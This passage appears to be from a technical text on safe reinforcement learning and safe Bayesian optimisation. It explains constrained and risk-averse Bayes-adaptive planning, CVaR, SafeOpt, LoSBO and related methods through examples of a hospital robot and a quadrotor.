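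Zhao and colleagues also calculate how many clean miles a new version of a car needs when the old version has driven 69 million. The answer depends on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. At 100% confidence, the new version needs no miles; at 99% it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the old version started with 90% confidence in the target, while the new one has only the comparison to go on. Past a certain point, more clean miles for the old version increase the number the new version needs, because they make it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and that the update made the car less safe.

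## Planning cautiously while still learning

The agent on the bridge filtered out dangerous actions but did not plan for what it might learn from a careful experiment. A Bayes-adaptive planner accounts for this learning, and designers can make it cautious in three main ways. They can cap the expected harm, have the agent maximise the CVaR of its return, or have it summarise its belief cautiously at every step of the plan. These methods guard against different failures and differ in how much the agent later learns.

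### A limit on expected cost

Designers may find it hard to defend an exchange rate such as $w=5$ between deliveries and near-collisions. A *constrained MDP* avoids it by giving each step a reward $R$ and a separate cost $C$. The agent looks for the highest expected reward among policies whose expected cost stays within a limit $c$. Lee, Jang and colleagues, in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, extended this to an agent that knows both functions but not the transition probabilities:

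$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le c$$

Both expectations average over the agent's belief as well as over chance.

The problem can be written as a linear programme. Its unknowns, $y(s,b,a)$, are the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action $a$ in hyper-state $(s,b)$. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these unknowns, and further equations require the visits to each hyper-state to match the arrivals from the others. In each hyper-state, the policy picks actions with probability proportional to $y$, so it may be random. For example, if driving fast all day would incur twice the allowed cost and driving slowly would incur none, one way to keep the expected cost within the limit is to toss a coin before each trip to choose the speed.

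Since there are infinitely many beliefs, Lee and colleagues use a finite sample of them. When an update leads to a belief outside the sample, the programme moves to a nearby sampled belief. They prove a bound on the resulting error in the achievable reward, but the bound grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. At the discount of 0.99 used in most of their tests, that factor is a million, so the bound is informative only if the sample is extremely dense. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps to the cost limit when it runs.

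In the experiments, the average cost stayed within the limit or very close to it. In one task, the agent had to walk past a cliff and incurred costs in cells near the edge. Tightening the limit from 100 to 30 cut the average cost from 65 to 26 and the average reward only from 166 to 150, because the agent took a safer detour. An earlier method broke the limit of 30, with an average cost of 55, and needed 207 minutes of computation instead of 1.5.

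A second task, balancing a pole on a cart, shows that tightening such a limit can worsen outcomes the limit doesn't cover. The cost was the cart's distance from the centre, and the reward was $-1$ for each fall. As the limit fell from 50 to 30, the discounted number of falls rose from 0.5 to 3.2, because the agent kept to the centre by letting the pole drop. The extra falls were unnecessary, since the agent's actual cost at the loosest limit was already only 30. The approximate model had put that cost at 49, so the agent accepted more falls to reduce a cost that the model had overestimated.

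The main objection to these limits is that they constrain only the average, so they can permit a very bad outcome in an unlikely case. Suppose the hospital allows an average of four near-collisions per 100 trips, the reward counts only deliveries, and the prior probability that the floor is slippery is 0.1. Driving fast on every trip causes about two near-collisions if the floor is not slippery and about 20 if it is, for an average of 3.8. This satisfies the limit and makes the most deliveries, so the optimal plan is to drive fast for all 100 trips, even after a dozen slips. Designers could penalize the bad cases more heavily, but Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) object in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* that it is unclear which penalties would produce the desired caution.

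With temporal-logic requirements, the designer doesn't have to choose penalties. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* uses a tree search that gives a branch the value zero and abandons it as soon as the requirement can no longer be met. It also uses the learned model to reduce violations during and after training. But the probability of success is still an average over the belief, so a policy that always fails in one building out of ten can score 0.9.

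### The worst cases of the whole return

Rigter and colleagues instead maximise the CVaR of the total return, which accounts for both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it. For a single trip by the lift that jams at random, this CVaR is $-45$, whereas CVaR applied only across models was 4.5, which made the trip look safe.

Their central result describes CVaR as the expected return against an adversary with a limited budget. The adversary can multiply the prior probability of each model $\theta$ by a factor $\delta(\theta)$, and each transition probability within that model by a factor $\xi_\theta$. The distorted probabilities must still sum to one, and the factors along any possible history must satisfy

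$$\delta(\theta)\,\xi_\theta(s_0,a_0,s_1)\,\xi_\theta(s_1,a_1,s_2)\cdots\xi_\theta(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\le\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

For any fixed policy, the lowest expected return the adversary can cause equals the policy's CVaR at level $\alpha$.

Suppose the robot gives equal probability to a slippery floor and a dry one, and plans one fast trip with $\alpha=0.1$. The adversary has a budget of 10. It can use a factor of 2 to make the slippery floor certain and a factor of 5 to raise the chance of a slip there from 0.2 to 1, so only the slip counts in evaluating the trip. Direct calculation gives the same result, since 11% of such trips end in a slip and the worst 10% are therefore all slips.

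#### The game and the search

To find a good policy, Rigter and colleagues turn this into a game, extending a construction by Chow and colleagues for ordinary MDPs. The game's state includes a number $y$, which starts at $\alpha$ and determines the budget, $1/y$. After each action by the agent, the adversary chooses a multiplier between 0 and $1/y$ for the probability of each possible next state. The next state is drawn from these distorted probabilities, and $y$ is then multiplied by that state's multiplier.

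For the robot, the adversary might raise the chance of a slip fivefold, from 0.11 to 0.55. If the robot slips, the remaining budget is 2. If it doesn't slip, the budget grows to about 20, because the adversary made that outcome less likely. Rigter and colleagues argue that optimal play in this game gives the best achievable CVaR.

The algorithm searches a tree that alternates between the agent's moves, the adversary's moves and chance outcomes. BAMCP is fast because it draws one model per simulation, but this algorithm cannot do the same because the adversary's legal moves depend on the averaged transition probabilities at each point in the tree. It therefore has to compute a posterior throughout the tree, which rules out complicated priors.

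The adversary also has a continuous range of moves. The search starts with one and adds others slowly, so that a point with 100,000 visits has about ten. It chooses each new move by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process to the moves tried so far, which gives a prediction and an error bar for every untried move. It then adds the move with the lowest prediction minus two standard deviations, because that move might hurt the agent most. Adding moves at random gave worse results for the same computation.

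#### Betting and driving

In the first test domain, a gambler starts with 10 units and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The chance of winning is unknown, with a prior mean of 10/11. In the second, a car crosses a town on four types of road with unknown delays. A stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time and a lane takes 7 or 8. Under the prior, the highway is faster on average, but one stretch in six takes 18 units. The table gives average returns over 2,000 episodes, with each environment drawn from the prior.

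| Agent maximises | Betting: worst 3% | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: all | Driving: worst 3% | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (BAMCP) | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR at 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

The tradeoff is clear in driving, where the 20% agent gives up 12 points on average and gains 6 in the worst fifth of cases. In the betting game, the gain at 20% is only 3 points, with standard errors of about 1 on each figure. The agent set to 3% hardly bets, because the prior leaves about a 7% chance that the odds are against the gambler, more than enough to fill the worst 3% of cases. The 20% agent still loses everything in those cases, so aversion to moderately bad outcomes does not protect against rarer and worse ones.

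A simpler method, which applied CVaR to the average model, also lost everything in the worst 3% of betting games, even when set to guard against them. The average model underestimates the probability of runs of failures, as it did for the robot's 100 trips. In the betting game, six losses in a row have a probability of 1.9% under the prior, but less than one in a million under the average model, where every round is won with probability 10/11.

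At the 3% level, the new search took 18 seconds per betting game, while a near-exact method took 8,620 seconds and could not handle the driving task. On the driving task, a policy trained by gradient ascent did slightly better than the search at 3% (23.9 against 23.5) but worse at 20% (24.7 against 27.8).

### Caution at every stage

A *Bayesian risk MDP* applies the risk measure repeatedly. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, replace the average over the belief in the Bayes-adaptive equation with a risk measure $\rho$, such as CVaR. Written for rewards, this is

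$$V(s,b)=\max_a\ \rho_{\theta\sim b}\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'|s,a)\,V(s',b')\Big)$$

The sum inside the brackets is still an ordinary average, so the measure protects against a wrong model but not against chance bad outcomes under a known model. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) adds a second risk measure for chance. Its example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. One measure covers the poorest 5% within each possible distribution, and the other averages over the worst half of the distributions.

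CVaR of the whole return is a *static* measure, which gives the adversary one budget for the whole episode. Stage-by-stage measures renew the budget at every step. Suppose a route has ten corridors, each with an independent 10% chance of being blocked, and each blocked corridor adds a minute. The average delay is one minute, and the static CVaR at 10% is about 2.8 minutes. Stage-by-stage CVaR at the same level is ten minutes, because it treats every corridor as blocked, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

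Lin and colleagues accept the repeated caution in return for *time consistency*, which means that a plan judged best at the start is still best by the same standard later. Static measures can lack this property. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lift is broken, which ends the trip and counts as 100 lost minutes. If the lift works, the robot chooses between a corridor with a 5% chance of a 50-minute delay and a detour that always takes five extra minutes. Before the robot leaves, the worst 10% of cases are all broken lifts, so the later choice doesn't affect the CVaR, and the robot can plan to take the corridor for its better average. Once the lift has worked, the corridor's CVaR is a 25-minute delay, so the detour is better because its CVaR is only five minutes.

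Stage-by-stage measures also lead directly to a Bellman equation, whereas Rigter and colleagues had to add $y$ to the state. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) completely characterises which risk measures are compatible with dynamic programming, among those that depend only on the distribution of returns.

#### How far the cautious value falls short

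Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the cautious value of a policy compares with its true value. They hold the belief fixed within each plan and update it between episodes. With $N$ observed transitions, the gap between the two values is approximately normal, and its centre is

$$-(I-\gamma P)^{-1}\,\frac{\gamma\,\sigma}{\sqrt N}\,k_\alpha,\qquad k_\alpha=\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}$$

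Here $\sigma$ measures how much the value varies between possible next states, adjusted for how often the data cover each state. $P$ is the policy's transition matrix, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. The matrix in front adds up the shortfalls from all later steps.

The cautious value is therefore too low on average, and the shortfall grows with risk aversion. The factor $k_\alpha$ is 0 for an agent that plans for the mean, 0.80 for one that plans for the worst half of its belief, 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. Four times as much data halves the shortfall, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns, without anyone adjusting it. In simulations with 10,000 to a million observations, the distribution of the gap approached the predicted one.

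The theorem assumes that data on every action the policy uses keep growing in proportion to the total data. An agent that avoids an action because its cautious value is low will not collect data on it, so the pessimism about that action can persist.

### When caution stops the learning

After the hospital robot slips, its belief that the floor is slippery is 0.53. If it plans for the average, it should run the braking test whenever at least six slots remain. If it instead maximises CVaR across its belief at the 50% level, it should never test, however many slots remain, because the worst half of its belief consists entirely of slippery floors, where the test only wastes a slot. The same is true at every stricter level. At milder levels the test can still be worthwhile, but only when at least eight slots remain at the 75% level, or 18 at the 60% level.

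The braking test endangers nobody, so by skipping it the agent gives up information it could gather safely. A limit on expected near-collisions would not discourage the test, because the test causes none, and its result could let the robot make more fast trips within the limit.

Wang and Zhou restore some exploration through randomness. At the start of each episode, their algorithm draws about $1/\alpha$ models from the posterior and plans for the CVaR of that sample. This is ordinary posterior sampling when it draws only one model, but as it draws more, the plans vary less between episodes and the agent explores less.

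One test of this approach used a bandit problem with ten actions and measured regret over 200,000 rounds. Agents that planned for the worst 50% or 20% of their belief did better than posterior sampling. The agent that planned for the worst 10% had the lowest regret up to about 50,000 rounds and the highest by the end. Its caution helped while data were scarce but later kept it from finding better actions.

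In a second test, on a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes, the best level of caution depended on how hard the holes were to escape. When an agent in a hole had a 10% chance of getting out at each attempt, planning for the worst 1% worked best. The best level was the worst 10% when that chance was 20%, and the worst 20% when it was 60% or 80%. When holes are easy to leave, an agent loses little by falling into one and learning that. The strictest level took 253 seconds to compute, compared with 34 at the 10% level, and was only slightly better than the others even where it did best.

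These results show that caution can make up for the reward it gives up, but because regret measures lost reward, they don't show how many falls occur. For problems with changing states, Wang and Zhou could prove a regret bound only after adding an exploration bonus.

### Keeping to the limit in every plausible model

Two methods from 2026 return to limits on expected cost but require them to hold in every model the agent still considers plausible, instead of on average across those models. In the hospital with the limit of four, two near-collisions on a dry floor could no longer offset 20 on a slippery one. Both methods also push the agent to explore.

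#### Falling back on a trusted policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a conservative policy trained in simulation or on old data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, checks each action the learning policy proposes by adding the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the conservative policy. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the conservative policy takes over. SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty to the cost wherever the learned model is uncertain, so it does not need to search for the worst model.

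The agent learns in a simulation that ends whenever this check would hand control to the conservative policy. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid the handover only where it can do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. Wendl and colleagues explain that the best policy may at first look unsafe under the worst plausible model, and that pursuing reward among policies already shown to be safe may never produce the data needed to show that the best one is safe too.

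They prove that, with high probability, the policy in every episode satisfies the limit and cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics of bounded complexity, and a model whose error bars contain the true values. It also assumes that, from every state, the conservative policy incurs no more cost than the best safe policy. This is a strong condition for the hospital robot, because driving slowly would have to be the safe choice even after driving fast had brought it into a crowded corridor.

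In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used in training, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout and performed at least as well as every competitor that also stayed within it. Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car roughly doubled the reward of its initial policy and stayed within the limit throughout learning.

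#### Checking sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, a method that does not switch policies. Before learning starts, SBSRL draws $M$ possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. After each episode, it clips them to the range still consistent with the data. The next policy must keep the expected cost below the limit by a safety margin in all $M$ versions.

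With enough samples, at least one is likely to be close to the true dynamics, and the margin covers the remaining difference. Vignola and colleagues use this to prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy satisfies the limit. They assume Gaussian noise, a known bound $B$ on how far the dynamics can depart from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe under all dynamics within that bound. The required sample size grows exponentially. For a system with four state variables and $B=3$, their formula gives a minimum of 197 million samples for 95% confidence that one is close enough. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

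Vignola and colleagues object that exploration bonuses need careful tuning and can send the agent to irrelevant places. SBSRL instead requires each policy to encounter, in expectation, a minimum amount of model uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest estimated reward already meets it. Learning stops when no safe policy can meet it. Under further smoothness conditions, the final policy is close to the best one the agent could have reached through an unbroken path of safe policies. The agent will not find a better policy if reaching it would require passing through unsafe ones.

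SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode of two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than a method that only explored for its first three or five episodes.

Another version, which the theorems do not cover, used neural networks instead of the Gaussian process. Starting from recorded drives, it learned to drive a race car past an obstacle made of tyres. Its cost was the energy lost in collisions. In three repetitions, it improved on its initial policy without exceeding the cost limit, while the version that used only the average estimate had higher costs during training.

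Both methods guard against a wrong model much better than against an unlucky run. Their limits apply to expected cost within each model, so a car that crashes badly on one run in fifty could satisfy them. Both papers leave limits on individual states to future work. The methods also assume learning in separate episodes, so someone has to put the car back at the start after each run.

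## Adjusting policy parameters through safe trials

Many machines have controllers with only a few adjustable numbers, called policy parameters. The hospital robot's top speed is one such parameter, and a drone's position controller may have two. Engineers tune these parameters by trying a setting, scoring the result and trying another. Each trial takes time and wears the machine, and a bad setting can wreck it. SOOPER and SBSRL learned how a machine's state changes from moment to moment, but with only a few parameters, it can be enough to learn how each setting scores over a whole trial.

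*Bayesian optimisation* automates the search by using a belief about how settings affect scores to choose each trial. The standard form favours settings that might score very highly, and early on these are often far from any tested setting. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, restricts the choice to settings that are considered safe under the current belief.

### A belief over an unknown function

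Suppose engineers test the robot by making it brake in front of a dummy. Let $g(a)$ be the distance left between the robot and the dummy after braking from top speed $a$, minus the clearance the hospital requires. A speed is safe if $g(a)\ge0$. The engineers know that 0.5 metres per second is safe, but not how much faster the robot can safely go.

A *Gaussian process* is a belief over whole functions. It gives a mean and a standard deviation for the function's value at every setting, and a *kernel* fixes how strongly the values at any two settings are correlated. A common kernel is

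$$k(a,a')=\kappa^2\exp\Big(-\frac{(a-a')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the standard deviation before any trial, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two settings must be before their values are nearly unrelated. If the prior mean is zero, then after $n$ trials with measurements $y$ and noise variance $s^2$, the mean and variance at a setting $a$ are

$$\mu_n(a)=k_n(a)^\top(K_n+s^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(a)=k(a,a)-k_n(a)^\top(K_n+s^2I)^{-1}k_n(a)$$

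The matrix $K_n$ contains the kernel values between tested settings, and the vector $k_n(a)$ contains those between $a$ and each tested setting. After one noiseless trial, the formulas give a mean of $\rho y$ and a standard deviation of $\kappa\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $a$ and the tested setting.

Say the robot stops with 0.6 metres to spare at 0.5 metres per second, and the engineers have chosen $\kappa=0.5$ metres and $\ell=0.4$ metres per second.

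| Top speed (m/s) | Mean margin (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Mean minus two standard deviations (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.20 |

If the engineers require the last column to be at least zero, they can now test any speed between 0.5 and 0.72. They cannot test 0.8 because the belief there is too uncertain, even though the mean is well above zero.

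### The SafeOpt loop

SafeOpt keeps one such belief about performance, here the number of deliveries, and one about each safety function. It then repeats these steps:

1. *Compute intervals.* At every setting, each function's interval runs from $\mu-\beta\sigma$ to $\mu+\beta\sigma$. The multiplier $\beta$ sets the interval's width.
2. *Certify a safe set.* The set contains the settings known to be safe at the start and those where the lower end of every safety interval is at least zero.
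3. *Find possible winners.* These are safe settings whose performance could still match the best guaranteed performance, meaning the highest lower end found so far.
4. *Find possible expanders.* These are safe settings where a very good safety result would certify at least one new setting.
5. *Test and update.* The algorithm tests the winner or expander with the widest interval and adds the result to its beliefs.

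When the engineers stop the search, they choose the safe setting with the highest guaranteed performance. Suppose the robot's second trial is at 0.7 metres per second. The safe range then extends to 0.88 metres per second if 0.45 metres remain, but only to 0.76 if 0.2 metres remain.

The original SafeOpt certified new settings as safe using a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how steeply a function can change. If the lower end of the confidence interval at a safe setting $a$ was $l(a)$, SafeOpt also certified every $a'$ for which $l(a)-L|a-a'|\ge0$.

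The proof of safety depends on the multiplier. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, use

$$\beta_n=B+4s\sqrt{\gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $\gamma_n$ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given about the functions, and $B$ limits the functions' complexity. With this choice, and a valid Lipschitz constant, they prove that every trial is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also prove that after finitely many trials the recommended setting is nearly as good as the best one the search can safely reach.

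### Tuning a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reported the first use of the method on a real robot. A small four-rotor drone had to move one metre and hold its new position, and each trial was scored on five seconds of flight. The two parameters were gains that set how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and to its velocity. The 10,000 candidate combinations deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. The starting gains were stable but performed poorly, and the safety limit ruled out settings that did significantly worse. This version certified settings directly from the intervals, with $\beta$ fixed at 2, and needed no Lipschitz constant.

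In 30 trials, the algorithm never tested a setting below the limit, and it ended with gains that moved the drone quickly and smoothly. The first three trials stayed close to the starting point, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the gains it was most uncertain about, which make the drone unstable.

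In the 2016 experiments, the drone had a serious crash when the only safety constraint was a limit on its performance score. The drone now had a more elaborate controller, with a time constant and a damping ratio to tune, and its score was its average distance from its intended position. The search moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped after the crash. Even if its intervals are reliable, SafeOpt can only protect against harms that the designers have included in a safety function.

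Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate. The search now stopped before it broke either limit, and it improved performance by raising the damping. In another test, the drone flew a circle with a one-metre radius under limits on rotation and average position error, and the algorithm again tested only safe settings.

To reach higher speeds, they treated the flying speed as a *context*, a condition that affects the results but the algorithm does not choose. Because the kernel also correlates similar contexts, trials at one metre per second provided evidence about slightly faster flight. The drone gradually reached 1.8 metres per second while staying within the limits, and the best settings became less aggressive as it went faster. A hospital could also treat the type of floor as a context. The guarantee would then need at least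 one known safe setting for every type of floor, and on a floor without one the algorithm would have to stop and ask an expert.

### The multiplier that nobody can calculate

The drone flights used $\beta=2$ instead of the theoretical multiplier, which Berkenkamp and colleagues considered too conservative for many experiments. They note that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over the whole search. With a 1% risk per trial, 30 independent trials would have a 26% chance of at least one failure.

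Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found no implementation of SafeOpt that used the theoretical multiplier. Researchers had set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4, and so lost the guarantee. The theoretical value is hard to use because it contains $B$, an upper bound on the function's *norm*, which measures how sharply the function varies relative to what is expected under the kernel. Under the robot's kernel, the margins at 0.5 and 0.6 metres per second have a correlation of 0.97. If both margins are one prior standard deviation above zero, a norm of about 1 is enough, but if one is that far above zero and the other that far below, the norm must be at least 8.

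Before running the trials, an engineer has no obvious way to know which kind of function the machine has. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some require exact values of the function, which the trials are meant to reveal, and numerical versions generally give lower bounds instead of upper ones.

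They then tested how much this matters. They generated 10,000 noisy datasets from each of 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, and checked whether the interval of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 27% of the datasets, with large differences between functions. Such a failure is harmless away from the safety limit, so they also ran the full search 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. They gave every version of the search a valid Lipschitz constant. In the table, performance is how far the function's value at the final setting had risen from the safety limit towards the function's maximum. The last row shows their own method, LoSBO.

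| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

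With the correct norm, SafeOpt's safety guarantee held, but nearly a third of the runs never got started. The multiplier is always larger than $B$, so a norm of 10 makes the intervals more than five times as wide as the usual constant does. For the hospital robot, a multiplier of 10 would certify speeds only up to 0.55 metres per second after the first trial, instead of 0.72. Guessing a high $B$ for safety therefore restricts which parameters can be tried, and an engineer who cannot estimate the norm cannot tell whether the guess is high enough.

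The drone's clean record is consistent with these results, since a method that tests something unsafe in 4% of its searches will usually complete a single search safely. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well in many applications, but conclude that in practice it produces cautious behaviour, not the strict safety described in its theory. This may be good enough for a cheap drone that survives most crashes, but not for automated brain stimulation, another of the method's applications.

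Besides the correct norm, the method needs a kernel that suits the function. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their kernel before the flights, because a kernel fitted to incoming data can produce intervals that miss the true function. Their confidence in the drone's safety therefore depended on a length scale and a prior standard deviation that they had chosen by judgement.

### A limit on steepness instead

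LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. After a trial at $a$ with measured margin $y$, it certifies every setting $a'$ for which

$$y-E-L\,|a-a'|\ge0$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes two steps. The true margin at $a$ is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L|a-a'|$ on the way to $a'$. If both limits are correct, every trial is safe, with no probability attached. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to test, so a poor kernel or a badly chosen $\beta$ can only slow the search down.

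Suppose the robot's braking margin shrinks by at most 2 metres for each extra metre per second of speed, and measurements of the margin are accurate to within 5 centimetres. The first trial then shows that speeds up to 0.775 metres per second are safe. The second trial, run at 0.7 metres per second, has a measured margin of 0.45 metres, which extends the safe range to 0.9 metres per second.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest that engineers can derive $L$ from the physics of the machine or from a detailed simulation. For the robot, they could estimate it from the brakes, the weight and the grip of the tyres. But grip depends on the floor, so if they derive $L$ for a dry floor and the building's floor turns out to be slippery, the margin can shrink faster than they allowed for, and LoSBO will certify dangerous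 speeds as safe. They also can't safely estimate $L$ from the trials, because those trials would already have to be safe.

Berkenkamp and colleagues had dropped the Lipschitz constant because they found it hard to specify and thought a kernel described smoothness more intuitively. But a steepness limit in metres of margin per unit of speed seems easier to defend and check than a norm. The experiments don't show how well engineers can set such a limit, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true functions and added 10%. There is also no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting. Its inventors suspect that it explores badly on some functions, although they did not find one.

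Both algorithms compare settings on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. At 100 values each, two gains give 10,000 combinations and six would give a trillion. A variant of LoSBO, which its inventors tested with up to ten parameters, avoids the grid by searching inside the regions that individual trials have certified as safe. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) avoids the grid in SafeOpt by solving a series of optimisation problems to choose each trial. On an industrial positioning machine, this version tracked its target 30% better than an existing safe learning method and needed a seventh as much computation as an exhaustive search.

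### Safe compared with what?

A fixed limit can make a new setting look worse than it is. On a crowded day the robot makes fewer deliveries at any speed, so a low count does not show that the new speed is worse than the old one. To compare them, the hospital would need to know how many deliveries the robot would have made at the old speed on the same day, which nobody observed because the robot was using the new speed.

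Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, estimate the missing outcome with *conformal prediction*, which uses a predictor's past errors to calculate a bound. They train the predictor on records of the old policy and measure its errors on held-out records. Suppose it predicts that the old speed would have given 12 deliveries today, and in 99% of the held-out records the true number was at most 3 above the prediction, so the bound is 15. If the hospital tolerates a loss of one delivery, the new speed must achieve at least 14 to count as safe. With the prediction of 12 alone, 11 deliveries would have counted as safe, even on days when the old speed would have achieved 15.

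The method then runs a version of SafeOpt that widens its intervals when unsafe results become too frequent. The goal is to keep the share of unsafe trials at or below a chosen rate $\alpha$. Because the bound fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the algorithm targets a stricter rate, $\alpha'=(\alpha-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.09 for $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

Avery and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated chemical reaction, film ratings and artificial data. In the film task, it had to recommend less popular films without disappointing viewers much more than the most popular films would have. The share of trials it flagged as unsafe stayed below the allowed 10%, and only a few of these were actually worse than the old policy by more than the tolerance. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded the allowed rate. A version of the algorithm given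 the old policy's true outcomes came closer to 10% because it did not need the extra caution. With a small tolerance, the algorithm often fell back on the old policy and improved less.

This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. At a rate of 10%, ten unsafe trials in a hundred are acceptable, and a shift that falls one delivery short counts the same as a disaster. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine. The bound also requires that the old records represent the new conditions or that the designers reweight them correctly. When the researchers introduced a sudden change into the artificial data and ignored it, the guarantee failed, most badly when the change came early.

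### Safe settings the search cannot reach

Suppose the robot's wheels shudder between 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, so that it brakes badly, but run smoothly again at 1.2. Driving at 1.2 is safe and gives more deliveries, but a search that starts at 0.5 will not find it. If $L$ is a valid limit on steepness, a trial at a safe speed can only certify speeds up to the point where the margin might reach zero. That point lies before the first unsafe speed, so no number of trials on the slow side can certify a speed beyond the shudder. The version that relies on the Gaussian process alone has a similar problem, because far from any trial its predictions return to the prior, where the lower end of the interval is well below zero.

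SafeOpt is guaranteed to come close to the best setting in the safely reachable set, though that setting may be much worse than the best safe setting overall. Berkenkamp and colleagues define this set by starting from the known safe settings, adding every setting that accurate measurements there could show to be safe, and repeating until nothing new appears. Unlike a search that follows the slope upwards, SafeOpt can leave a local peak within the set.

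If the engineers can also adjust how early the robot brakes, a combination of high speed and early braking may connect the two safe regions. They can also give the search a second starting point at 1.2 metres per second if a simulation or another hospital's robot provides good evidence that this speed is safe. Fiedler and colleagues cite GoSafe, a method that uses a backup controller. If such a controller can take over before a trial does damage, the engineers can try a setting they could not certify.

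## Inferring reward parameters from imperfect human input

SafeOpt and LoSBO look for the setting with the best score and take the score as given. This can fail badly, as when one of the drones crashed because its score counted only its distance from the intended position. The hospital robot's weight of 5 on near-collisions could be wrong in a similar way. Its designers chose the number with certain corridors in mind, and driving data cannot correct it.

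A Bayesian agent can treat the 5 a designer wrote as evidence about the weight the designer intended, just as it treats a slip as evidence about the floor. To do this, it needs a likelihood, which here is the probability that a designer who intended a given weight would have written 5. Demonstrations and comparisons can also serve as evidence, each with its own likelihood.

### Why a fixed proxy becomes dangerous

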